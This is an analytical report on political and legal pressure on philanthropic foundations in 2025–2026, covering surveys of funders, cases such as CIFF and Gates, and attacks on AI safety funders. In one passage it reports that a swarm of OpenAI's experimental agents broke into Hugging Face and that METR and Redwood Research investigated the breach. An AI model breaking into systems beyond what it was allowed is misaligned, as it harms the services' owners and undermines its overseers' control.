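*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) extends this protection to pressure on third parties. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to treat an insurer's violations leniently if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. By the same reasoning, a Treasury official could not threaten a foundation with an audit to make it drop a grantee. Officials can still criticise the grant harshly, so the foundation would have to show that an official had threatened it. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages, so even a group with a good claim may collect no damages.

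### Why an investigation deters anyway

Even a charity that expects to win in court generally can't use Section 7428 to stop an audit, however weak the case, because the section applies to the IRS's final decision. A criminal investigation may be worse, because grand juries work in secret and the charity may not know what prosecutors suspect.

A charity's donors may leave even if they think revocation is unlikely. Someone who cares about immigrants can give to a different immigration charity, get the same deduction and avoid the risk. Nonprofit advocates were already warning of a chilling effect in June 2026 (Slowey, 2026, *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee*). They have an interest in saying so, but donors do have a reason to switch.

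Suppose a charity raises $10 million a year and has a 95% chance of keeping its exemption. If donors who provide a quarter of its income stay away for the three years the case lasts, it loses $7.5 million, plus its legal costs. Even if a court restores the exemption, the court can't make those donors give the money they withheld.

A foundation considering a grant to such a charity can most easily avoid trouble by funding a different organization. It gives up one grant among hundreds, whereas an investigation could occupy its lawyers and senior staff for years.

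## How funders responded in 2025 and 2026

In response to the Trump administration's threats, some foundations stopped grants, some changed the words they used, some made their grants harder to see, and a larger number gave more money. Surveys suggest that few foundations felt seriously threatened, but the surveys closed before the administration's most serious actions, and most invited foundations did not respond.

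### Who answered the surveys, and when

In January 2026, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that advises donors, published the largest survey, *A Sector in Crisis*, by Buteau, Smith Arrillaga and colleagues. The center wrote to the heads of 763 independent and community foundations that each give away at least $5 million a year, and 227 (30%) replied. Only 9% of respondents saw a significant risk to their foundation's ability to operate freely, and 11% reported backlash or opposition to its mission.

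The questions asked about the "current context", which covered the year's federal legislation, executive orders and budget decisions. That wording grouped together a foundation that rescued a food bank after a federal budget cut and one that hired lawyers after a threat from the White House.

The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which presses foundations to give more to marginalised communities, surveyed a narrower group. *Hide or Speak* (Maulbeck and Armey, 2026) describes its survey of 233 large funders that gave more than a tenth of their money to underserved communities. Only 41 replied (18%), nearly all of them progressive-leaning. Some 98% of respondents agreed that a constitutional crisis could be unfolding, which is a weaker claim than that the country was already in one. The question also steered them towards agreeing. It cited academics' worries about democratic decline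 and said that some officials and legal experts thought a constitutional crisis "could be unfolding", then asked whether the respondent's institution agreed.

The same organisation also reviewed 773 foundation websites, a method that doesn't depend on foundations replying. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Retreating From Race* (2026), nearly 10% of the foundations deleted or played down references to race or gender between November 2024 and March 2025.

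All three studies came early. The survey of progressive funders closed on 4 September 2025, six days before Charlie Kirk's killing, and the larger survey closed on 24 September, the day before Trump signed NSPM-7. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how worried foundations were in 2026, after the IRS had opened criminal investigations and prosecutors had charged the Southern Poverty Law Center.

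Foundations that didn't answer could also change this figure considerably. The 9% who saw a significant risk amount to about 20 foundations. If another 100 of the 536 that didn't reply saw the same risk, the true share would be about 16%. Maulbeck and Armey offered anonymity and encrypted their survey, but they acknowledge that the stifling of free speech may have deterred some funders from replying. A foundation's president may also not know about grants that programme officers were too nervous to propose.

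| Response | How common | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping grants | No reliable count; a few named cases | Funders rarely announce it or give politics as the reason |
| Changing words | Nearly 10% of 773 websites; about a quarter of 41 progressive funders | The grants may have stayed the same |
| Hiding grants | No count; several accounts from interviews | A well-hidden grant looks like no grant |
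| Giving more | 64% of 227 foundations gave emergency grants; 30% raised their payout | Much of it was a response to federal budget cuts |

### Changing words

Maulbeck and Armey found that a slightly lower share of foundations, nearly one in 12, had edited their websites, but that these foundations supplied roughly a quarter of the sample's giving to marginalised communities. Big funders were therefore more likely to edit their sites. One likely reason is that Trump's January 2025 order against diversity programmes called for investigations of the largest foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted 346 foundations that could be investigated.

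A foundation that edits its website but continues its grants has made only a mild retreat. One foundation leader told Maulbeck and Armey's interviewer that the board had not changed the amount it committed to racial equity, only "the terms we use to talk about that work publicly". Changing the terms could be a sensible precaution, but a foundation could also say this while it decides whether to renew the grants.

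Funders also passed the pressure on to their grantees. Only one of the 41 progressive funders had asked grantees to remove controversial language, though seven more were considering it. But in a survey of 246 Black-led nonprofits, more than half said they had felt pressure to tone down their language about race, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Maulbeck and Armey, citing the same research, report that only 15.4% of Black-led groups had been advised to avoid mentioning race. The two figures probably measure different things, since a group can feel pressure without receiving explicit advice.

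Some funders asked for much more than small changes in wording. Omi Bell runs Black Girl Ventures, which supports entrepreneurs and has always been open to people of all races. She told the Chronicle that a funder considering a grant had asked whether she would remove "Black" from the organisation's name. Another nonprofit leader told Buteau and colleagues that a funder had "marked up our proposal like a fifth grade paper".

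About one in seven of the 408 nonprofits in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey had replaced some written communications with spoken ones. Historians will therefore have fewer written records of what funders asked of nonprofits.

### Stopping grants

The clearest retreat by a named funder came from London. In October 2025, *Inside the Trump-Induced ‘Chilling Effect’ on Liberal Philanthropy* (Kaminsky, 2025) reported that Christopher Hohn, the British billionaire who chairs the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF), was halting all the charity's donations in the United States. CIFF's own announcement, *Update for our partners* (2025), describes a narrower decision. On 8 October or shortly before, its board decided to stop funding American nonprofits "as a precautionary measure" until the authorities clarified the law and its enforcement. CIFF would move contracts to organisations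 outside the country.

CIFF explained that it was "no longer confident in our understanding of the US policy environment" for foreign funders. It said its focus was work outside the United States, and its largest reported grants to American organisations in 2024 fit that description fairly well. *Major foundation pauses grants to US, citing unclear policy changes* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) lists four, including $7.3 million to PATH, a global health organisation, and $6 million to the Carter Center. The four totalled about $33 million, or 5% of CIFF's grants that year.

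CIFF may also have been responding to criticism from a conservative campaign group, which its statement did not mention. Americans for Public Trust had attacked Hohn by name a few weeks earlier. *The Foreigner Radicalizing U.S. Policy* (2025), the group's report, calculated that CIFF had given American organisations more than $553 million between 2014 and 2023, and objected to CIFF's support for climate litigation and protests. According to Giving Compass, CIFF did not say which policies had prompted its decision. The attack probably contributed, since a foreign charity that had paid only for children's health overseas would have had less to fear. But NSPM-7 was also less than two weeks old, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

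CIFF's decision was a retreat, because it stopped funding groups it still valued when it was unsure what the American rules were and how officials would apply them. Ravelo (2025) reported in *Here's what CIFF says it will do more, and less of* that Miles Kemplay, a CIFF executive, called the decision "extremely painful" and said it affected the whole portfolio. CIFF could redirect health money through a charity in Nairobi or Geneva more easily than it could redirect money for American climate campaigns.

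Criticism of CIFF's past grants continued after the halt on new ones. In February 2026, a witness before the House Ways and Means Committee named CIFF among five foreign charities that she said had spent almost $2 billion on American policy fights (Sutherland, 2026).

The Gates Foundation's break with Arabella Advisors is harder to classify. Arabella was a consulting firm that managed several large nonprofit funds, and Republicans often attacked it because some of its clients funded Democratic causes. On 24 June 2025 the foundation told its staff it would stop making grants to funds Arabella managed, according to a New York Times report summarised in TheWrap's *Bill Gates Cuts Support of Nonprofit Network Benefiting Democrats*. The foundation had paid or pledged these funds about $450 million over 16 years.

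The internal announcement did not mention politics. It said teams were "increasingly working directly with programmatic partners" instead of going through intermediaries. The foundation also called the move "a business decision" in a statement quoted in Pearce's *Bill Gates Cuts Off Dem Dark Money Network*. This explanation is believable because the Gates Foundation has been narrowing its priorities and plans to close in 2045, as Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026) describes, and the closing date gives it a reason to stop using intermediaries.

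But Arabella was also a liability that Gates could easily drop. Some global health groups that used the firm began distancing themselves from it to keep their relationship with Gates, which suggests that Gates objected to Arabella and not to their work. The best test of the role of politics would be whether Gates also dropped intermediaries that no politician had attacked. Without that evidence, politics is only a likely contributing cause. The decision came months before Kirk's death, so it can't have been a response to the crackdown that followed.

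Arabella later dissolved, even though, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the District of Columbia's attorney general had investigated claims that it broke nonprofit tax law and concluded that they were unfounded.

Most of the funders that have pulled back from racial justice groups have not been publicly named. Kiyomi Rollins, who runs a community hub in Atlanta, told the Chronicle that longtime funders had become slower to return her calls, if they called back at all. She would not name them because she might need their money later. Other groups in the South have cut as much as half their staff after losing foundation and government support, but nobody has worked out how much each loss contributed. Aaron Dorfman, the president of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, has "no question" that some foundations have pulled back from explicitly racial grantmaking. He is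 well placed to know, but his organisation campaigns for more of this grantmaking.

### Hiding grants

Several funders in Maulbeck and Armey's study said they were still paying for racial equity work but being quieter about it. Others had increased their giving without announcing it. The study included only eight interviews, so it can't show how common this quiet giving is.

Besides concealing its own grants, one community foundation ran a network on a secure online platform to coordinate services for immigrants. Its city had wanted to coordinate them, but officials worried that freedom-of-information laws would force them to release records that could endanger immigrants or the people helping them.

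Some funders have also moved towards unrestricted grants. Maulbeck and Armey explain that the law protects an unrestricted gift more clearly as free speech, whereas it may treat a grant agreement with conditions as a contract. But most foundations make unrestricted grants simply because grantees in trouble need flexible money. In the larger survey, 42% had increased unrestricted giving. Whatever the motive, a tax return that lists "general support" doesn't reveal which project the funder had in mind.

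Private foundations can't keep their grants secret for long, because the 1969 Act makes them list their grants publicly. They can still keep quiet about a grant's purpose, or avoid publicizing it in the year when attention would do the most harm. In the 1960s, the Voter Education Project similarly left its funders' names out of press releases.

### Giving more

Most foundations that changed their practices became more generous. Of those in the larger survey, 64% had made emergency grants and 30% had raised their payout above what they had planned for 2025. The median increase was 2% of the endowment. For a foundation with the survey's median endowment of $187 million, that would be about $3.7 million on top of a legal minimum of roughly $9.4 million.

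Foundations' response in 2025, when the federal government was cutting nonprofits' funding, was smaller than their response to Covid-19. Buteau and colleagues note that most foundations in 2020 said they would give more than they had budgeted, even though the government was also supporting nonprofits that year.

Increased giving is weak evidence that a foundation is defying government pressure. A foundation could double its grants to food banks, drop an immigrant rights group, and still be counted in the survey as having stepped up its giving. Foundations that fund social justice were slightly more likely than others to have made emergency grants, but they were also slightly more likely to have changed their programmes' goals, and the figures don't show in which direction. One leader complained of seeing large, established foundations move "more and more towards so-called noncontroversial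 areas of work".

Some of the extra money went to groups under attack. One community foundation's board raised discretionary funding by 20%, with a focus on civil liberties, immigrants, communities of color and LGBTQ people. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *70 Plus Foundations Meet the Moment and Pledge to Increase Their Grants* that the MacArthur and Freedom Together foundations had publicly increased their spending.

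Roughly two-thirds of foundation leaders thought their foundation had been effective in its willingness to take risks, but only about a third of nonprofit leaders said this of their funders.

### Refusing in public

In April 2025 MacArthur and about 20 other organisations issued a joint statement defending their "First Amendment right to give". Within days 394 organisations had signed it, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A second letter followed on 17 September, after Vice President Vance accused Ford and Open Society of encouraging violence. The signatories condemned political violence and rejected attempts to use it to restrict "freedom of speech and the freedom to give". They included Ford, Open Society and the Tides Foundation, as well as less exposed funders such as the Bush Foundation, according to ThePrint.

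The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facing Free Speech Threats, Foundations Prepare for Next Volley* (2025) reported that the second letter had more than 150 signatories by 22 September. That was a respectable number for a week when officials were threatening funders by name, but far fewer than had signed in April. Fear is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the coalition also had to move quickly, and some boards may have hesitated to sign anything about a murder that was still in the news. Neither letter committed signatories to keeping a particular grant, and the September letter did not mention the Trump administration directly.

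Some foundations continued their work on racial justice. The Packard Foundation created a racial justice programme in July 2025, after its five-year initiative on the subject had ended. The Nathan Cummings Foundation kept its strategy on racial, environmental and economic justice after its lawyers confirmed that its grantmaking was legal. Its president, Rey Ramsey, who is also a lawyer, thinks assessments of legal risk can "run amok". The foundation does not choose grantees strictly by race, so its grantmaking was easier to defend than that of a fund open only to Black applicants.

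Most big grantmakers did not close programmes in response to Trump's diversity order, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as the exception. The initiative is a company, but much of its grantmaking goes through an affiliated private foundation, and fear of losing that foundation's tax exemption may have played a part. Mark Zuckerberg also runs Meta, which has a great deal at stake in Washington. Henry Ford II had a similar problem in 1955, when controversy over a foundation was hurting his car company.

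By June 2026 the Council on Foundations was trying to win over the public. In an interview with Fortune (2026), its president, Kathleen Enright, listed nonprofits she had relied on that week, including the hospital that gave her an MRI, her church, and her daughter's honor society. Her examples show why tax exemption matters, but the White House was not threatening honor societies. This kind of appeal protects the sector as a whole better than it protects the immigration and racial justice groups that make some funders nervous.

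Open Society's refusal was the most significant because it was the administration's main target. It said that it did not fund terrorism, and dozens of nonprofits condemned the campaign against it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Progressive Nonprofits Condemn Trump’s Targeting of George Soros and His Foundations* (2025). It also decided to keep its American programmes and go to court if necessary. Devex's *NGOs face fight or flight moment against Trump attacks* contrasts this stance with CIFF's.

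CIFF could leave the country and continue most of its work. Open Society had far more to lose by retreating, because it would have had to abandon grantees at the centre of its mission. Retreating would probably also have given it very little protection, since prosecutors could still have investigated the grants it had already made.

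## Political hostility toward funders of AI safety work

The administration's main targets in 2025 and 2026 were funders of left-wing causes. Funders of AI safety work also drew criticism, and by September 2026 senior officials were denouncing the movement many of them come from. But as of late November 2026, no subpoena or formal inquiry aimed at an AI safety funder had become public.

### The funders and their money

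Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given $7 billion so far and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

Much of Coefficient Giving's funding has nothing to do with AI. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. Coefficient also funds work on farm animals, housing and pandemics.

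The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, compares how much the main funders give specifically to AI safety. Its compiler warns that the numbers are often best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and funder, mostly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
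| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder backed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI | None | $250 million |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025. The $1 billion guess for 2026 looks too high. If Coefficient gives $2 billion in total and GiveWell gets half, spending the other half on AI would leave nothing for animals, housing or pandemics. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. That giving had already grown quickly. Grants for technical safety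 research, one part of the total, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

Far more money may follow from employees and founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two companies' share listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give nearly $40 billion, about a third of what all American foundations gave in 2024. Many of these donors will support other causes, and the money depends on the listings going ahead (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

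### Coefficient's legal bodies

Coefficient Giving is a group of legally separate organisations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a limited liability company, and most of its researchers work for a nonprofit. Neither organisation makes grants. The money comes from the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, a 501(c)(4) group called the Action Fund, and donor-advised funds.

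Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy explained why it had chosen to be a company rather than a private foundation. A foundation's running costs would have been tax-deductible, but its staff would have had less freedom to work on anything other than grants to charities. Open Philanthropy wanted to be able to recommend investments, such as one in the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods, and gifts to 501(c)(4) groups.

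The foundation is more exposed to political pressure than the company. Open Philanthropy said that the grants it recommended most commonly came from Good Ventures, which had no employees of its own. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The payout rule therefore requires Good Ventures to give away roughly $500 million a year.

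Good Ventures was also large enough to face the top rate of the foundation tax that the House proposed in 2025, which was never enacted. On investment income of $600 million, it would have owed $60 million instead of about $8 million.

### From grantees to donors, 2023 to 2025

Members of Congress first asked about the groups these donors funded. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee questioned how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, planned to award grants for AI safety research. A likely recipient was RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign groups had tried to shape American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research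 group that Open Philanthropy had also funded.

Both requests were fairly ordinary. Members of Congress have good reason to ask how an agency picks its grantees, and the foreign-agent law applies to groups regardless of their views on AI.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked the donors themselves in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks claimed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving that do the most good. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin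 and Sam Bankman-Fried, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. Bankman-Fried was a poor example of a continuing threat, since his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed in 2022 and a court had convicted him of fraud.

Sacks cited polling as evidence that the donors' money had influenced public opinion. In the polling, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, and those differences could also explain the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the donors' money had created the public's fears, one would expect people to worry about the dangers the donors emphasise, but those are different.

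Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and thought the technology had enormous potential. Later that month it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, which it says reflects its growing work with many donors. Sacks's post is unlikely to have caused the change, since an organisation can hardly plan a new name in a week or two.

### The Bull Moose report and Humans First

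In 2026, the conservative group Bull Moose Project published the most sweeping version of the charge, *The $43 Billion Machine*. Its summary describes a network of donors and Anthropic insiders who have spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. It puts their political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

Those totals are a bad measure of AI safety funding. Most of the $43 billion hasn't been given yet. The list of funders includes Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, technology billionaires whose interests extend well beyond AI safety. The supposed front groups include Arabella Advisors and the Tides Foundation, which conservatives were attacking long before AI became an issue. The summary also combines Coefficient's grants with $135 million in political donations, which must have come from somewhere other than Good Ventures because it can't lawfully give to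 candidates.

The funders' partisan lean is still a weakness. If the donors behind a field give to only one party, politicians in the other party will naturally be suspicious of research from that field, however careful it is.

Working with conservatives has also drawn accusations. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, runs Humans First, which published a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks has made much the same charge. A funder looks partisan if it supports only progressive groups, but supporting conservative ones may look like an attempt to hide its involvement.

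### The campaign of September 2026

The attacks became much more frequent after AI companies called for caution. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rivals supported some form of slowdown or outside oversight. Trump called the warnings a hoax, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, wrote that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

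Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War then joined in, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, also found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

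Nolan and Forlini think that opponents of regulation were using effective altruism to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation. The movement was an easy target because its members were mostly young, white, male and highly educated, and 70% of them leaned left, according to a 2024 survey. The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

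In the week of 24 September, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author accused the movement of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of caring about "shrimp over families", a reference to effective altruists' work on animal welfare. AFP later called it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House. The memo is therefore much better evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to think than of what the government planned to do.

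The memo was aimed mainly at Amodei. It involved philanthropy partly because his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. By then the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic had sued. Some of the hostility to AI safety funders probably results from that dispute and could fade if the two sides settle it.

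Not all officials have been hostile to AI safety itself. Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a powerful new model had led officials to reconsider about a year later. Dislike of effective altruism also crosses party lines. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

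### The data-centre letters

Republicans in Congress have formally requested investigations of AI critics other than AI safety funders. On 21 July 2026, Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House members asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked groups that oppose American data centres and other AI infrastructure. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) names Neville Roy Singham, whose network was also the subject of that month's Ways and Means subpoenas, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, but no AI safety funder.

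In their broadest request, the members asked whether any organisation engaged in public advocacy on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register as a foreign agent. AI policy groups often work on limits on selling advanced chips to China, and some of them may take money from abroad, for instance from a Swiss funder like Macroscopic. But the letter is about money connected to hostile governments, so using it against these groups would be a stretch.

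In their September letter about Singham's network, committee chairmen Jason Smith and John Moolenaar asked the Treasury and the IRS whether charities had helped finance the campaign against data centres. According to RedState's conservative account, *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), they cited a report linking the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns in 14 states. Those campaigns had allegedly contributed to ten moratoriums and one permanent ban. The chairmen also said Singham's network had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups.

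There is some evidence of foreign interference in this debate. OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It found that the operators were exploiting existing disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opponents as foreign-directed. None of this involves Moskovitz or Tallinn, whose grantees mostly worry about what AI systems might do, not about electricity bills.

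The closest thing to a demand for an inquiry into AI safety funders came from outside government. In mid-September Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, called for Congress to investigate the funding of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His post received nearly 5 million views, but no committee is known to have acted on it. An IRS audit is harder to rule out, because the IRS does not announce audits and foundations have little reason to publicise them.

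### The case against concentrated funding

Critics have a good argument, which doesn't depend on foreign money or a secret plan, that shared funding can make warnings about AI seem more independent than they are. A few donors pay for much of the research on AI's dangers, for groups that campaign on that research, and for fellows who advise officials about it. The Bull Moose Project notes that Coefficient has funded fellowships whose members worked in Senate offices, the State Department and the Department of War. Coefficient also supplied most of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's funding as of 2025, according to Protos, although Tarbell doesn't let donors control its reporting. A senator who heard the same warning from a scientist, an advocate, an aide and a reporter might not know that one donor supported them all, and might think that each had reached it independently.

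The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, applies this argument to events in the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the break-in for OpenAI and published a 91-page report in August. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Meanwhile, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI research. Encode AI, an advocacy group that receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped organise the letter.

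The Review concludes from this that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Its evidence is mostly that the people involved know one another. It lists their accounts on an effective altruism forum, their former jobs, a marriage and a past relationship. Such ties are normal in a small field where people move between organisations, and activists in most causes try to use dramatic events. The donors didn't cause the breach, and the investigators were chosen by OpenAI, which had a strong incentive to play it down.

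Agreement between these groups still deserves less weight because they share a funder. Researchers who depend on the same donor as the advocates may share that donor's assumptions even if no one tells them what to write. This is a good reason to want some evaluators with other funding.

Bass also alleges a conflict of interest, claiming that Moskovitz and Tuna's money ultimately supports METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. The couple moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes put it at no more than 0.8% of the company, and a 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Protos reported Bass's claims without checking them.

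Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. That answers the suggestion that he is enriching himself. But if Bass is right about METR's funding, a foundation that gains when Anthropic prospers is helping to pay for assessments of whether Anthropic's models are safe. METR takes no money from AI companies for its assessments, and it could address most of the remaining concern by publishing how much it receives from donors who own shares in those companies.

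### How the funders and the movement replied

Berger's main defence is that nobody else would have paid. He told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy, that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. This is a strong case for making the grants, but it also supports much of the critics' point, since a field that exists because of a few donors will tend to reflect their judgment.

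Coefficient has begun to bring in other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of its total and more than twice as much as the year before. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had always meant Coefficient's research to be available to any donor who shared their principles. More donors will make Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but if they all follow the same advice, the field will gain few independent views on what to fund.

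Critics of the donors also tend to leave out the AI industry's spending on the other side. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes Leading the Future, a political committee with $100 million from the AI industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had proposed safety standards for AI. The committee's $100 million is a quarter of what Coefficient is thought to have given for AI safety in 2025, but the committee can spend it all on elections, which Coefficient's charities can't do.

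The effective altruism movement has no leader to answer for it, but Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them. He saw the attention as a chance to open up rather than retreat. Robinson also pointed out in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI, and the $1 billion for GiveWell supports this claim.

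Others have distanced themselves from the label "effective altruism". Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother insists that he isn't a member of the movement. Berger admitted that the label "has a lot of baggage" but said that the movement's goal was still central to Coefficient's work, and that Coefficient still funded much of its infrastructure. He said that being weird has drawbacks, but that philanthropy ought to take on causes that most voters would not support.

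Coefficient had already been building up its political staff. In July 2026 it hired Caleb Watney, who cofounded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank, as its first managing director of public policy. He oversees its American AI policy work and its relations with the government, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

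## What the cases have in common, and whether AI safety funders could retreat

Funders have usually retreated before the government imposed any penalty. In most of the cases since 1952, officials were still investigating or threatening when a grant ended, and often they took no further action. The last two rows of the table describe the situation in late November 2026.

| Case | Accusation | Government tool | Formal outcome | Grants dropped | Grants defended | Evidence that scrutiny caused the retreat |
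|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and Reece committees, 1952–54 | Subversion, then harmful social science | Hearings | Two reports; main proposals failed | Rockefeller's for Kinsey's sex research | Rockefeller's for the Cornell civil liberties studies | Moderate |
| Fund for the Republic, 1955–56 | Helping communists | IRS and congressional investigations | No known penalty | None known, but it banned some hires and required unanimous votes on awards | A study of blacklisting | Strong for the new rules |
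| Patman's campaign and the 1969 Act | Tax avoidance and political grants | Hearings, then a law | Penalty taxes and limits on grants | Ford's for the Mexican-American Youth Organization; some for voter registration | Most of Ford's relating to African Americans | Moderate for Ford, weak for other funders |
| Trump administration, 2025–26 | Paying for political violence; foreign influence | Presidential orders, criminal investigations, subpoenas | Charges against the SPLC; no publicly known revocation | CIFF's to American groups; some for racial justice | Open Society's American programmes | Strong for CIFF, weak for unnamed funders |
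| AI safety funders, 2023–26 | Spreading fear of AI to win control over it | Speeches, and letters about grantees | No publicly known inquiry into a funder | None known | Coefficient's AI grants | Too early to judge |

The 1969 Act penalised grants like the one Ford had made for voter registration in Cleveland, but in the other cases no law required the funder to stop.

The dropped grants were usually a small part of the funder's work. The Rockefeller Foundation's funding for Kinsey was a tiny fraction of its budget, and CIFF's largest reported American grants were a small share of its giving. Open Society's American programmes, however, were central to its mission, and it chose to fight for them.

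Funders also tended to drop grants they already doubted. Alan Gregg had suggested tapering off Kinsey's funding years before Reece's hearings, and the Gates Foundation was already moving away from intermediaries when it left Arabella. The Cornell studies kept a strong advocate inside Rockefeller and survived. Hostile officials seem to have mattered most when the decision was already close. The table probably understates the retreat because it can't include grants that nobody dared to propose.

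Two of the groups funded by Neville Roy Singham have accused the House committee that subpoenaed them of McCarthyism (Dorgan 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*). The comparison is partly fair, but the congressional committees of the 1950s could do little more than embarrass a foundation. Prosecutors and the IRS now have presidential orders to investigate funders, so an investigation could do a funder more harm today.

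### A rule for risky grants

Suppose a funder is comparing a controversial grant with the best safe use of the same money. On a simple calculation, it should make the controversial grant if

V > p × L

Here V is the grant's extra value over the safe alternative, p is how much the grant adds to the chance of an investigation, and L is the loss an investigation would cause the whole funder. That loss includes legal fees, staff time, gifts that other donors withhold, and unrelated grants that the funder has to delay.

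As an invented example, let V be $2 million and L be $40 million. The break-even p is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. If the grant adds 3 percentage points to the chance of an investigation, its expected cost is $1.2 million and the funder should go ahead. At 8 points, the expected cost is $3.2 million and the funder should choose the safe alternative.

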